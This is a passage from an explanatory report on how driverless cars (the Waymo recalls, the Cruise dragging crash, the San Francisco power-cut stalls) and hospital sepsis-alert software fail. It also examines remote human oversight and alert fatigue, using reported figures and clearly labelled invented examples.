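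Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events on three days. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp and entered planned roadworks. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to detect closures. On 18 May, in the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

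The report gives two causes, which may have acted separately or together. Some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, and some gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second cause resembles the school bus defect because in both cases the software ranked a sensible aim above a signal that should have come first.

The clustering of incidents matters as much as their total. When five cars running the same software drive past ramp closure signs on one day, they most likely failed for the same reason, and the crew working behind the cones may face a series of cars making the same mistake.

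Waymo restricted freeway driving again after the May events. It began installing new software on 16 June, returned to freeways on 25 June and finished the update by 29 June. The new version recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also expanded what remote assistance can do for a car that has entered a zone. The restrictions show that Waymo can stop driving in certain conditions while it looks for the cause of a problem, which it declined to do in Austin during the hours when children travel to and from school.

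According to Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), an Albanian news site article, California's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed a further restriction in November 2026, barring Waymo from the state's freeways after cars entered closed sections. The article cites no official order, so the claim is unconfirmed. If true, the June remedy may also have been incomplete.

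### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. No school bus was involved, but the collision is the best available evidence of how a Waymo responds when a child steps out from behind a vehicle, which is the danger school bus laws exist to prevent.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a queue of five vehicles waiting at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car, coming the other way at 17 mph, braked but struck her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote agent did one of a driver's jobs properly by calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the side of the road.

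Waymo says that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. In a statement that Blad quotes, the company adds that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so a collision at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14. If the model is right, the girl may have avoided a serious injury because software was driving.

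However, the comparison starts with both cars already doing 17 mph. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) examines whether the car was cautious enough in the first place, given that it was near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. An attentive driver might have slowed down before the girl appeared.

A small difference in speed could have mattered. With the same braking over the same distance, a car that slows from 17 to 6 mph would have stopped completely from about 16 mph:

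√(17² − 6²) = √253 ≈ 15.9

The car was well within the 25 mph speed limit where the crash happened, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 12 metres earlier. A rough calculation from Waymo's own figure for the impact suggests that a car keeping to 15 mph for a few more metres might not have hit her.

In the school bus recall report, Waymo pointed out that a car's sensors continued to scan for pedestrians while it drove past a bus, so a child still had some protection. That is true, and in the Santa Monica collision this protection greatly reduced the impact but did not prevent it. Sensors that detect a child only once she emerges cannot fully replace a rule that keeps the car stopped while she is still out of sight.

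### Why a low crash rate can coexist with a failed signal

Waymo says its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo calculated these figures itself, but NPR notes that independent analyses by the website Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI also found its cars safer than human drivers.

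School Bus Fleet reports that human drivers committed the vast majority of the school bus violations in Austin. Waymo's 24 were about a third of one percent of the 7,000. On East Oltorf Street, five human drivers also passed the bus without being misled, as the Waymo was by someone in Michigan.

All of this can be true even if the stop arm fails to stop Waymo's cars, partly because most illegal passes harm nobody. Suppose, to use an invented number, that 1 pass in 10,000 hits a child. Twenty-four passes would then have about a 1 in 400 chance of causing any collision, so we would expect Waymo's record of no injuries at school buses whether or not its cars have good backup protection. At the same rate, 7,000 passes by human drivers would produce an average of 0.7 collisions.

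An average can also hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers injure 100 people over a certain distance, one of them a child catching a school bus. A fleet that injures 10 people over the same distance, three of them children catching school buses, has cut total injuries by 90% but tripled injuries among those children. Most people would probably still prefer the fleet, but they would want its makers to fix the problem at school buses, which the overall figure would not show.

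A crash rate built up over years measures the software versions that did the driving, and a new version can behave differently in a situation too rare to affect the rate. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, and the release that made them drive away from stopped buses came out the following month.

In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Waymo claimed more narrowly that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Human drivers are the right comparison, but the recall report doesn't give their rates and mentions only that the company's safety board reviewed how often people pass buses illegally. Waymo has said that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country. Checking the claim would also require a complete count of the times the cars failed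 to stop, as well as the number of encounters and failures for human drivers. In its December letter, NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Austin's cameras count the human drivers who pass a bus illegally, but the district's published figures don't include how many stopped.

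## Stopping as the fallback: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in the 2025 power cut

When a driverless car cannot continue normally, it usually pulls over or stops where it is. A stationary car cannot run anyone over, and the software can brake without first working out exactly what has gone wrong. Driverless trains do much the same, and signals keep other trains away from one that has stopped.

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, used several versions of this fallback, according to the investigation report it made public after a serious crash (Cruise, 2024). A car with a moderate fault would pull over to the side of the road. If it lost part of its main driving system, it would slow gradually and avoid places such as junctions. If it lost the whole system, it would brake quickly and stop in its lane. Staff would then collect it.

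Engineers call the stopped state a "minimal risk condition", but the risk does not have to be the lowest available. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the industry document defining the term requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

Whether stopping is safe depends on things a driver would check without much thought. The car's software needs accurate information about the car's own state, including whether it has just hit something and where that thing is now. The car also has to stop where it won't cause harm, so not on a level crossing or at the entrance to a fire station. The number of cars that stop at once matters too, because a city can cope with one stationary robotaxi much more easily than with one at every other junction.

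### The crash on 2 October 2023

Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate its dealings with regulators after the crash, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical causes. Their combined report is detailed, but Exponent relied on Cruise's data, and the published version leaves out passages that Cruise considered confidential. Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and Smith (2024), a legal scholar, noted that the firm described Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'.

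At about 9:29 p.m., a Cruise car with nobody inside was crossing Market Street in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. Both had a green light. A woman was crossing ahead of them against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed in front of the Cruise car and then paused in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

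| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit the woman at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She landed in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The software commanded braking and a slight turn to the right |
| 0 | The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | The car stopped |
| 1.83 | It set off again to pull over, with her underneath |
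| 5.8 | The software detected a mismatch between the wheels' rotations and began another stop |
| 8.8 | The car came to rest, about 6 metres further on |

Exponent calculated that the car would have just avoided her if it had started braking when she landed, about half a second earlier than it did. Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit her too. A driver who began to react when the Nissan struck her would have needed roughly 3.1 to 4.2 seconds to respond and stop, but would have had only 2.9 seconds.

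Koopman is less forgiving. The software was tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and it predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision. But it only checked whether either would enter the Cruise car's path, not whether they might hit each other. The car held its speed for about a second after the Nissan hit her and then accelerated slightly. Koopman argues that a collision in the next lane is a good reason to slow down, since nobody can predict where the people involved will end up. This seems right, although slowing down might have reduced the force of the impact without preventing it.

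There is less dispute about what happened after the collision. Exponent accepts that an alert driver would have realised the car had hit something and would not have driven on before finding out what.

### A rule for ordinary collisions

After a collision, the software in a Cruise car chose between staying put and pulling over out of traffic. The company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) says the choice depended on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The car used machine learning to predict people's movements, but this choice appears to have followed rules that engineers wrote.

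Pulling over suits most minor collisions. If another car scrapes a robotaxi's door, leaving the robotaxi in the lane blocks the street and risks a second crash. Cruise also had reason to keep lanes clear because its cars had drawn heavy criticism for getting stuck in traffic and obstructing emergency crews. Koopman suggests this criticism may have influenced the design.

The software determined where the impact had occurred from the positions it had been tracking just before. The woman was lying close to the front of the car, where the lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the response to a side impact was to stop in the outermost lane.

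The car was already in the outermost lane, so even the wrong response should have left it where it was. But Cruise's digital map had mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software calculated that the car still had to reach an acceptable stopping place. It had been stationary for less than a tenth of a second. Either a correct map or a correct judgement of the impact would probably have kept it still.

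Much of the trouble in Tempe began when Uber's software kept reclassifying a pedestrian. Cruise had guarded against one consequence of that problem by having its software treat anything other than a vehicle like a pedestrian after a collision. But the software misjudged the woman's position. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side of the car the whole time, and the software briefly detected them, but it did not track them or identify them as part of a person.

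The car reached 7.7 mph with her underneath. Her body resisted its movement enough to make the wheels turn at different rates, which triggered a fallback designed for a faulty car. Koopman cites an estimate in Quinn Emanuel's report that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres). Both the stopping rule that caused the dragging and the one that ended it operated without recognising that anyone was under the car.

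Exponent found no broken sensor and no software fault in the ordinary sense, which makes this the kind of danger that ISO 21448 covers.

### Five seconds too late

Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving again. According to internal interview notes, one saw the woman on the bonnet in a slightly delayed video and could "see and hear the bumps", and another saw the car pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of these two people only after Cruise's mass redundancies, and could not interview them.

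If the car had waited a little longer, one of them might have told it to stay where it was. Koopman recommends waiting like this after any detected collision, even if it annoys other road users. If the collision only scraped a door, the wait would block the lane for a few more seconds. He also argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, since a person in the car would have felt the impact and could have stopped the second movement.

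Emergency crews arrived about eight minutes after the crash. They asked the remote staff, over the car's communication link, to keep the car still while they freed the woman. A bystander had called emergency services, and Koopman found no indication that anyone at Cruise had. The woman survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

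### The recall

On 7 November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 units of its driving system because a car might pull over when it should stay still, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it. The remedy was an update to the software that detects collisions. Cruise said a car with the update would have stayed still on 2 October.

The recall report doesn't explain how the update achieves this. Cruise might have made the software better at locating a person after an impact, or it might have made the car stay put by default whenever the person's location is uncertain. The second approach would protect against more kinds of mistake, including ones nobody has seen. Koopman's suggestion of waiting for remote staff has the same advantage.

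The rest of Cruise's driverless fleet kept operating with the old rule for about three weeks. Cruise's chief executive justified this by calling the crash an extremely rare event, and it was indeed the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in over five million miles. But the company did not finish checking whether the fault could recur until 23 October. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits the next day, and Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere on 26 October.

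Regulators might have acted sooner if Cruise had been more open about the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about it before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had intended to inform officials by playing the full video, but that connection problems probably disrupted the playback in three of the meetings. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud in those meetings. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead officials, though it interviewed only Cruise's side.

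### San Francisco's dark traffic lights

In 2023, Cruise's car moved when it should have waited for a person. During the 2025 power cut in the same city, people took too long to answer many of Waymo's cars, which had stopped to wait for them.

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the area went dark. Drivers must treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and Waymo designed its cars to do the same. In some cases, though, a car would also request confirmation from remote assistance that it was safe to proceed, and would stay stopped until somebody replied. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when it was starting out, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

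Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a fuller account. Its cars encountered the first dark traffic lights at about noon and had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose sharply, replies slowed, and some cars stayed stopped at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

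Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 cars that spent time in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that Waymo counted as needing outside help. Many cars stopped more than once, so some later accounts were wrong to report more than 1,500 stalled cars. The total also includes stops in ordinary congestion. Even if every stop had happened at a dark light, there would have been roughly one stop for every four or five lights crossed.

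More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, but that figure would include a car that blocked a junction for an hour first. Waymo declined to tell city officials how long its cars had obstructed traffic, and had at first tried to keep the number of stops confidential as well.

Waymo attributes most of the gridlock to the outage itself, which is plausible because police had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions. But human drivers in those 829 cars could each have decided when to cross, while Waymo's cars sent their confirmation requests to a much smaller group of people. Sharing staff this way works well on an ordinary day, when few cars need help at once.

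### How a queue swallows a fleet

An invented example shows how suddenly such an arrangement can fail. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and 10 remote staff, who each take half a minute to answer a request. Together they can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car makes a request every 100 minutes, so 10 requests arrive each minute and about 5 of the staff are busy. The company appears to have twice as many staff as it needs.

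Then the traffic lights fail, and each car makes a request after every 10 minutes of driving. If all 1,000 cars kept moving, they would send 100 requests a minute, five times as many as the staff can clear. They cannot all keep moving, because each car waits for its answer. The queue therefore grows until so few cars are driving that the staff can keep up with them:

cars driving ÷ 10 minutes = 20 requests a minute

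cars driving = 200

The other 800 are waiting. Each waits 800 ÷ 20 = 40 minutes, drives for 10 minutes, and then rejoins the queue. Throughout, every member of staff is working at full speed and may be giving good answers.

The queue also grows quickly, at first by 80 cars a minute. About 500 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and if a manager takes half an hour to decide whether the surge is serious, most of the fleet will already have stopped.

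| Situation | Cars driving | Cars waiting | Time each car waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day, 10 staff | Nearly all | About 5, all being served | Half a minute |
| Power cut, 10 staff | 200 | 800 | 40 minutes |
| Power cut, 20 staff | 400 | 600 | 15 minutes |

Doubling the staff still leaves more than half the fleet stuck. It would take about 50 people to keep nearly all the cars moving, ten times as many as are busy on a normal day. Reducing the number of requests would avoid the need for extra staff. If each car needed help only once every 50 minutes of driving, the original 10 people could just about cope.

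Waymo has not published its request rates or answering times, so the example does not reconstruct what happened in San Francisco. It is also too simple. Staff who hurry may make more mistakes, and one wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first, because a car stuck behind another stationary robotaxi cannot move even after its request is answered. He suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays longer than a shortage of staff would explain.

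### Emergency services on hold

The county's transportation agency, SFCTA, says that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services during the outage. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and firefighters were blocked at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. At a state hearing in January, Waymo's representative had described a "small number of instances" of obstruction, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). SFCTA's count fits that description, but the phrase doesn't convey how serious a 40-minute delay is for an ambulance.

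Firefighters who find a Waymo car in their way can phone the company and ask its remote staff to move it. This backup also failed during the power cut. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that city staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and that one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, Waymo blamed the surge in requests from its cars for slowing both the hotline and remote assistance. This made the hotline unreliable when the emergency services most needed it. The mayor reached Waymo's management almost immediately through personal contacts, which fire crews are unlikely to have.

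Even when a crew reaches the company, the remote staff cannot always move the car. Waymo counted 62 cars that had to be retrieved on site, mostly by its own roadside teams or tow trucks, and knew of two that emergency crews had moved. But the city's emergency management director, Mary Ellen Carroll, told the supervisors that crews had moved many, according to The Voice of San Francisco. She objected to crews becoming "default roadside assistance".

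Officials learned at the same hearing, on 2 March 2026, that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines for a national fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. It is unclear whether 70 was the whole workforce or the number on duty at one time. If it was the whole workforce, far fewer would have been available on a Saturday evening.

Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how the city could rely on people in the Philippines to assess an emergency in San Francisco. Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, replied that their location had made no difference in the outage. He is probably right, because local operators would have had the same queue. Jain also said that Waymo could provide more remote assistance when demand rose, but the company would not tell the supervisors how many people it had added. If the invented example is any guide, extra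 staff would have to start work within minutes to make much difference.

A California law passed in 2024 gave robotaxi companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. It also lets emergency services order the cars to avoid an area. A company could meet the 30-second rule on most days with a small team, so the useful test is whether crews can still get through that quickly when a third of the city has no power.

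### Waymo's changes and its critics

Waymo made two main changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now sets off an internal alert, which should prompt managers to act sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Jain says cars that meet dark lights there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

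This should make requests rarer, which in the invented example helps more than hiring a few more people. But it also removes a human check when junctions are most confusing. Waymo's cars crossed 7,000 lights, without incident according to the company, but a remote assistant had first approved some of those crossings, and Waymo has not said how many. The figure is therefore weaker evidence that cars can cross safely without asking.

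Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), called the jam an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed. The times in Waymo's filing give this some support. The company had nearly five hours between the first dark lights and the surge in requests, and it took almost another hour to suspend the service. Waymo says that it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the electricity company's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic. Both are reasonable grounds for finishing trips already under way, but weaker grounds for accepting new ones.

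Smith thinks the trouble goes back to the definition of a safe stop. He has argued for four years that the minimal risk condition should include a minimum standard that a stopped car must meet. In his view, a car that waits for help in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, has arguably not reached that condition. It might then count as level 3 automation, which relies on a person to take over, rather than level 4. A minimum standard would have made it harder to count a car in the middle of a junction as safely stopped, though it would not have sped up the answers to Waymo's requests.

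### When the phone network fails too

A power cut puts out traffic lights, so driverless cars request more remote help. It can also cut off that help, because the requests and replies travel over a mobile phone network that also needs electricity. Many phone masts have backup batteries, but these eventually run down. The power cut is then a common-cause failure, disabling both the traffic lights and the cars' link to remote staff.

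Smith raised this possibility soon after the outage but said he was speculating. In its account, Waymo blames the backlog of requests and does not mention a network failure. In the invented example, if the network went down, the 10 staff could not answer any requests, and hiring more would not help. Each car would stop the next time it needed confirmation and stay stopped. About 630 of the 1,000 cars would be stationary after ten minutes, and about 950 after half an hour.

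Waymo's new blackout message is better suited to this danger, if it reaches the cars early. One instruction at the start of an outage could save a car from making dozens of requests later. But an earthquake might knock out the traffic lights and the network in the same minute, before anyone could send it. The car's software would then have to infer the blackout from the dark lights it had already passed, or find somewhere harmless to stop without help. Firefighters who found a stopped car in their way might be unable to phone the company, and would have to move it themselves.

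## Sepsis software in hospitals: alarms and advice that clinicians must check

During San Francisco's power cut, Waymo's remote staff received more requests than they could answer. Software that warns of sepsis can overload hospital staff in a similar way on an ordinary day. Sepsis is a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and about one in three people who die in American hospitals has it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality.

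Early sepsis is hard to recognise because a fever, a fast pulse or confusion can have many other causes. Hospitals traditionally rely on three protections. Nurses regularly take measurements such as blood pressure and breathing rate, and notice when a patient looks worse. They follow escalation rules for when to call a doctor, often based on a score that rises as the measurements become more abnormal. A senior doctor then reviews patients whose diagnosis or treatment is uncertain. These protections are imperfect. *Comparison of early warning scores for sepsis early identification and prediction* covered 45,776 hospital visits and found that six common scores were poor at identifying patients with sepsis.

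Sepsis software can raise an alarm or give advice about treatment. In both cases, the main safeguard against its mistakes is a clinician, who has to recognise a false alarm, notice a patient the software missed or refuse to give a harmful dose.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems supplies electronic patient records to more than half of American hospitals. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, a fairly simple form of machine learning that calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes from data in the patient's record. Staff receive an alert if the score reaches a threshold.

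Hundreds of hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before outsiders had tested it properly. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an evaluation in 2021, using records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019.

The researchers measured discrimination, which is how often the software gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63%. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics.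 Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%, while producing alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Epic objected that Michigan had set a low threshold, which increases false alarms. A higher threshold would have reduced them but missed more patients. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company also cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that associated its software with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis.

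### The number of alerts for each case

These figures are enough to work out how many patients staff would have to check for each true case:

38,455 stays × 0.18 ≈ 6,920 stays with an alert

2,552 − 1,709 = 843 of those patients had sepsis

6,920 ÷ 843 ≈ 8

Staff who checked each patient once, at the first alert, would therefore examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. (*Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021) corrected the originally published figure of 15.) But the software recalculates the score every 15 minutes, so the same patient can trigger alerts repeatedly. If clinicians responded to every alert, they would need 109 checks to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next four hours. Assuming a modest five minutes per check, this would take about nine hours.

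Even the figure of eight patients per case overstates the software's usefulness, because clinicians had already recognised many of these cases. Only 183 of the 843 patients had still not received antibiotics three hours after sepsis began. An alert was most likely to help these 183, who made up one in 38 of all patients with an alert.

The same figures also show how the software performed when clinicians were slow. About 60% of the patients it missed still received timely antibiotics, which gives this approximate breakdown.

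| Patients with sepsis | Alert | No alert | Share with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received timely antibiotics | 660 | 1,025 | 39% |
| Did not | 183 | 684 | 21% |

Compared with patients treated on time, the alarm was about half as likely to sound for patients treated late. This makes it a poor backup, since those are the patients who need one. The comparison isn't completely fair, because some alerts may have prompted the timely antibiotics, but later research points to the same conclusion.

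University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study in which the tool did no better than a coin toss when it was given only information from before patients had received tests or treatment. The tool's first version used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who suspected an infection and prescribed them could raise the score. The score then partly reflected the doctor's own suspicion. Like the alarm wired to a fuel tank's faulty gauge, the tool was not an independent layer, because it was least useful when the doctor had not suspected anything.

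### Alert fatigue

When a system raises seven false alarms for every true one, staff start to respond more slowly or not at all. This is called alert fatigue, and it also contributes to doctors overriding prescription warnings. Nurses who ignore an alert after hundreds of false ones are making a reasonable guess and will usually be right, but they may also ignore a true one, because it looks exactly the same.

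*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. It attributes this to workload as well as the model's errors. The figure may also understate how often staff respond to alerts, since a nurse might see one and go straight to the patient without acknowledging it.

Still, a low response rate can cancel most of an alarm's value. Suppose that software flags a third of sepsis cases, as at Michigan, and staff respond to 13% of its alerts. If they respond at random, the alarm and the response work together in only about 4% of cases:

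0.33 × 0.13 ≈ 0.04

These numbers come from different hospitals, so 4% isn't an estimate for either. But improving the software alone would not help much. If it flagged every case and staff still responded to only 13% of alerts, 87% of the patients would get no benefit.

Repeated alerts about a problem that staff already know about are particularly harmful. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed clinicians who had used an older alarm based on fixed rules. One doctor complained that it prompted staff to order another blood test whenever anyone opened the patient's chart, even after a clinician had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis.

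### Epic's second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that uses a more flexible kind of machine learning and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran the largest independent test, reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems after each had switched to the new version, while the old one ran silently in the background. Discrimination, or how well a model separates patients with sepsis from those without it, was 82% to 92% for the new version and 65% to 84% for the old one. The new version was better at every site.

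It also depended less on clinicians' suspicions, which made it much closer to an independent layer of safety. When the researchers used only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, discrimination fell only slightly, to between 80% and 90%. For the cases it caught, the software typically gave a warning 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinician's first order.

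The alert burden remained high. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts but could not make the remaining ones more accurate.

A model can score well in a study and still annoy staff, partly because of how researchers evaluate it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many evaluate it once per patient, for example by the patient's highest score. This gives the software many chances during a stay to produce a high score, but a nurse looking at one alert has to decide whether that score means anything. When Wong and colleagues instead judged each score separately, by whether sepsis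 followed within four hours, discrimination fell from 82–92% to 75–86%.

Two groups of patients still depend heavily on bedside staff. In the first hour, the new version's scores are unreliable until a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The second group, which is harder to count, is patients whose sepsis clinicians never recognised or treated. The study left them out because its definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics. If the software also missed these patients, its measured performance would be no worse.

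The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alarms, and the researchers recommend testing the model locally. They did not measure whether the model saved lives.

### TREWS and prompt confirmation

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning system developed at Johns Hopkins University, is the best-known example of a sepsis alarm that clinicians answered. In the version that Henry and colleagues studied, the developers had responded to clinicians' feedback by making the system wait for a sign of organ damage before sending an alert. The alerts therefore gave less early warning, but doctors who went to the bedside could usually see something to confirm or reject.

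Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS produced 31,591 alerts in 469,419 screened visits, or about 7%. Staff recorded an evaluation of 89% of the alerts, while studies of other systems typically reported response rates of 6% to 45%. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

| Software | What staff check | Checks for each true case |
|---|---|---|
| Epic, first version | Each patient once | 8 |
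| Epic, first version | Every alert, for sepsis within 4 hours | 109 |
| Epic, second version | Each patient once | 4 to 8 |
| Epic, second version | Every alert, for sepsis within 4 hours | 24 to 69 |
| TREWS | Each alert that staff evaluated | About 3 |

The TREWS figure is not strictly comparable, because the clinicians who confirmed sepsis had already seen the alert, which may have influenced them. But even if only a third of the alerts seemed worthwhile to staff, that was apparently enough for them to keep looking at the alerts.

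In a 2022 study, Roy Adams and colleagues examined outcomes among 590,736 patients monitored by TREWS. HealthDay's *Early Warning System Can Identify Sepsis Patients* (2022) calls it a prospective cohort study, meaning that the researchers followed patients forward in time but did not assign them to different treatments. They focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis who had triggered an alert before receiving antibiotics. Patients were less likely to die in hospital if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. After adjustment for other differences, Physician's Weekly puts the reduction at 3.3 percentage points, or 18.7% in relative terms, which is roughly 14 deaths per 100 patients instead of 18.

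The result is encouraging but cannot prove that prompt confirmation saved those lives. According to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*, one reason is that a late response may indicate a small or overwhelmed team, whose patients might do worse with or without an alert.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 1,000 patients are on quiet wards, where 10% die, and 1,000 are on busy wards, where 20% die. Staff promptly confirm 80% of alerts on the quiet wards and 40% on the busy ones, but confirming an alert doesn't affect any patient's outcome.

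| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt confirmation | 800 quiet + 400 busy | 80 + 80 | 13.3% |
| Late or none | 200 quiet + 600 busy | 20 + 120 | 17.5% |

Prompt confirmation appears to prevent about four deaths per 100 patients even though it does nothing. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were and for other factors, but only those they had measured. Bias could also make prompt confirmation look worse than it is, if staff hurried to the patients who looked closest to death.

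The study's second limitation is that TREWS had flagged every patient in the comparison. The study therefore compares fast responses with slow ones and provides little evidence about outcomes in a hospital without TREWS. Only a trial that randomly assigns the alarm to some wards or patients could test that properly. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found one such trial among 11 studies of sepsis alerts. In that trial, in Thailand, 68% of patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% in the other group. Faster antibiotics could plausibly reduce deaths, but this result does not show that they did.

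### The AI Clinician

An alarm leaves the treatment to the doctor, but the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues at Imperial College London published in 2018, recommends doses. It covers two treatments for the dangerously low blood pressure that sepsis can cause: fluids through a drip, and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. Too little of either can starve the organs of blood, too much can injure the patient, and doctors disagree about the best balance.

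The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions tend to lead to a reward. It could not experiment on patients, so it learned from the records of people whom doctors had already treated:

1. The researchers divided each patient's stay into four-hour periods and grouped similar conditions into 750 "states".
2. They sorted the doses that doctors had given into 25 combinations, five levels of fluid by five of vasopressor.
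3. They gave the program a reward if the patient survived and a penalty if the patient died.
4. The program estimated which combination in each state led to the best outcomes, allowing for the states that were likely to follow.

But learning from records can mislead a model, because doctors give the largest doses to the sickest patients, who are also the most likely to die. Unless the records capture everything that made those patients sicker, large doses can look harmful. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) recounts that critics found early models of this kind recommended nonsensical actions and under-treated people with severe sepsis, which this problem may help explain.

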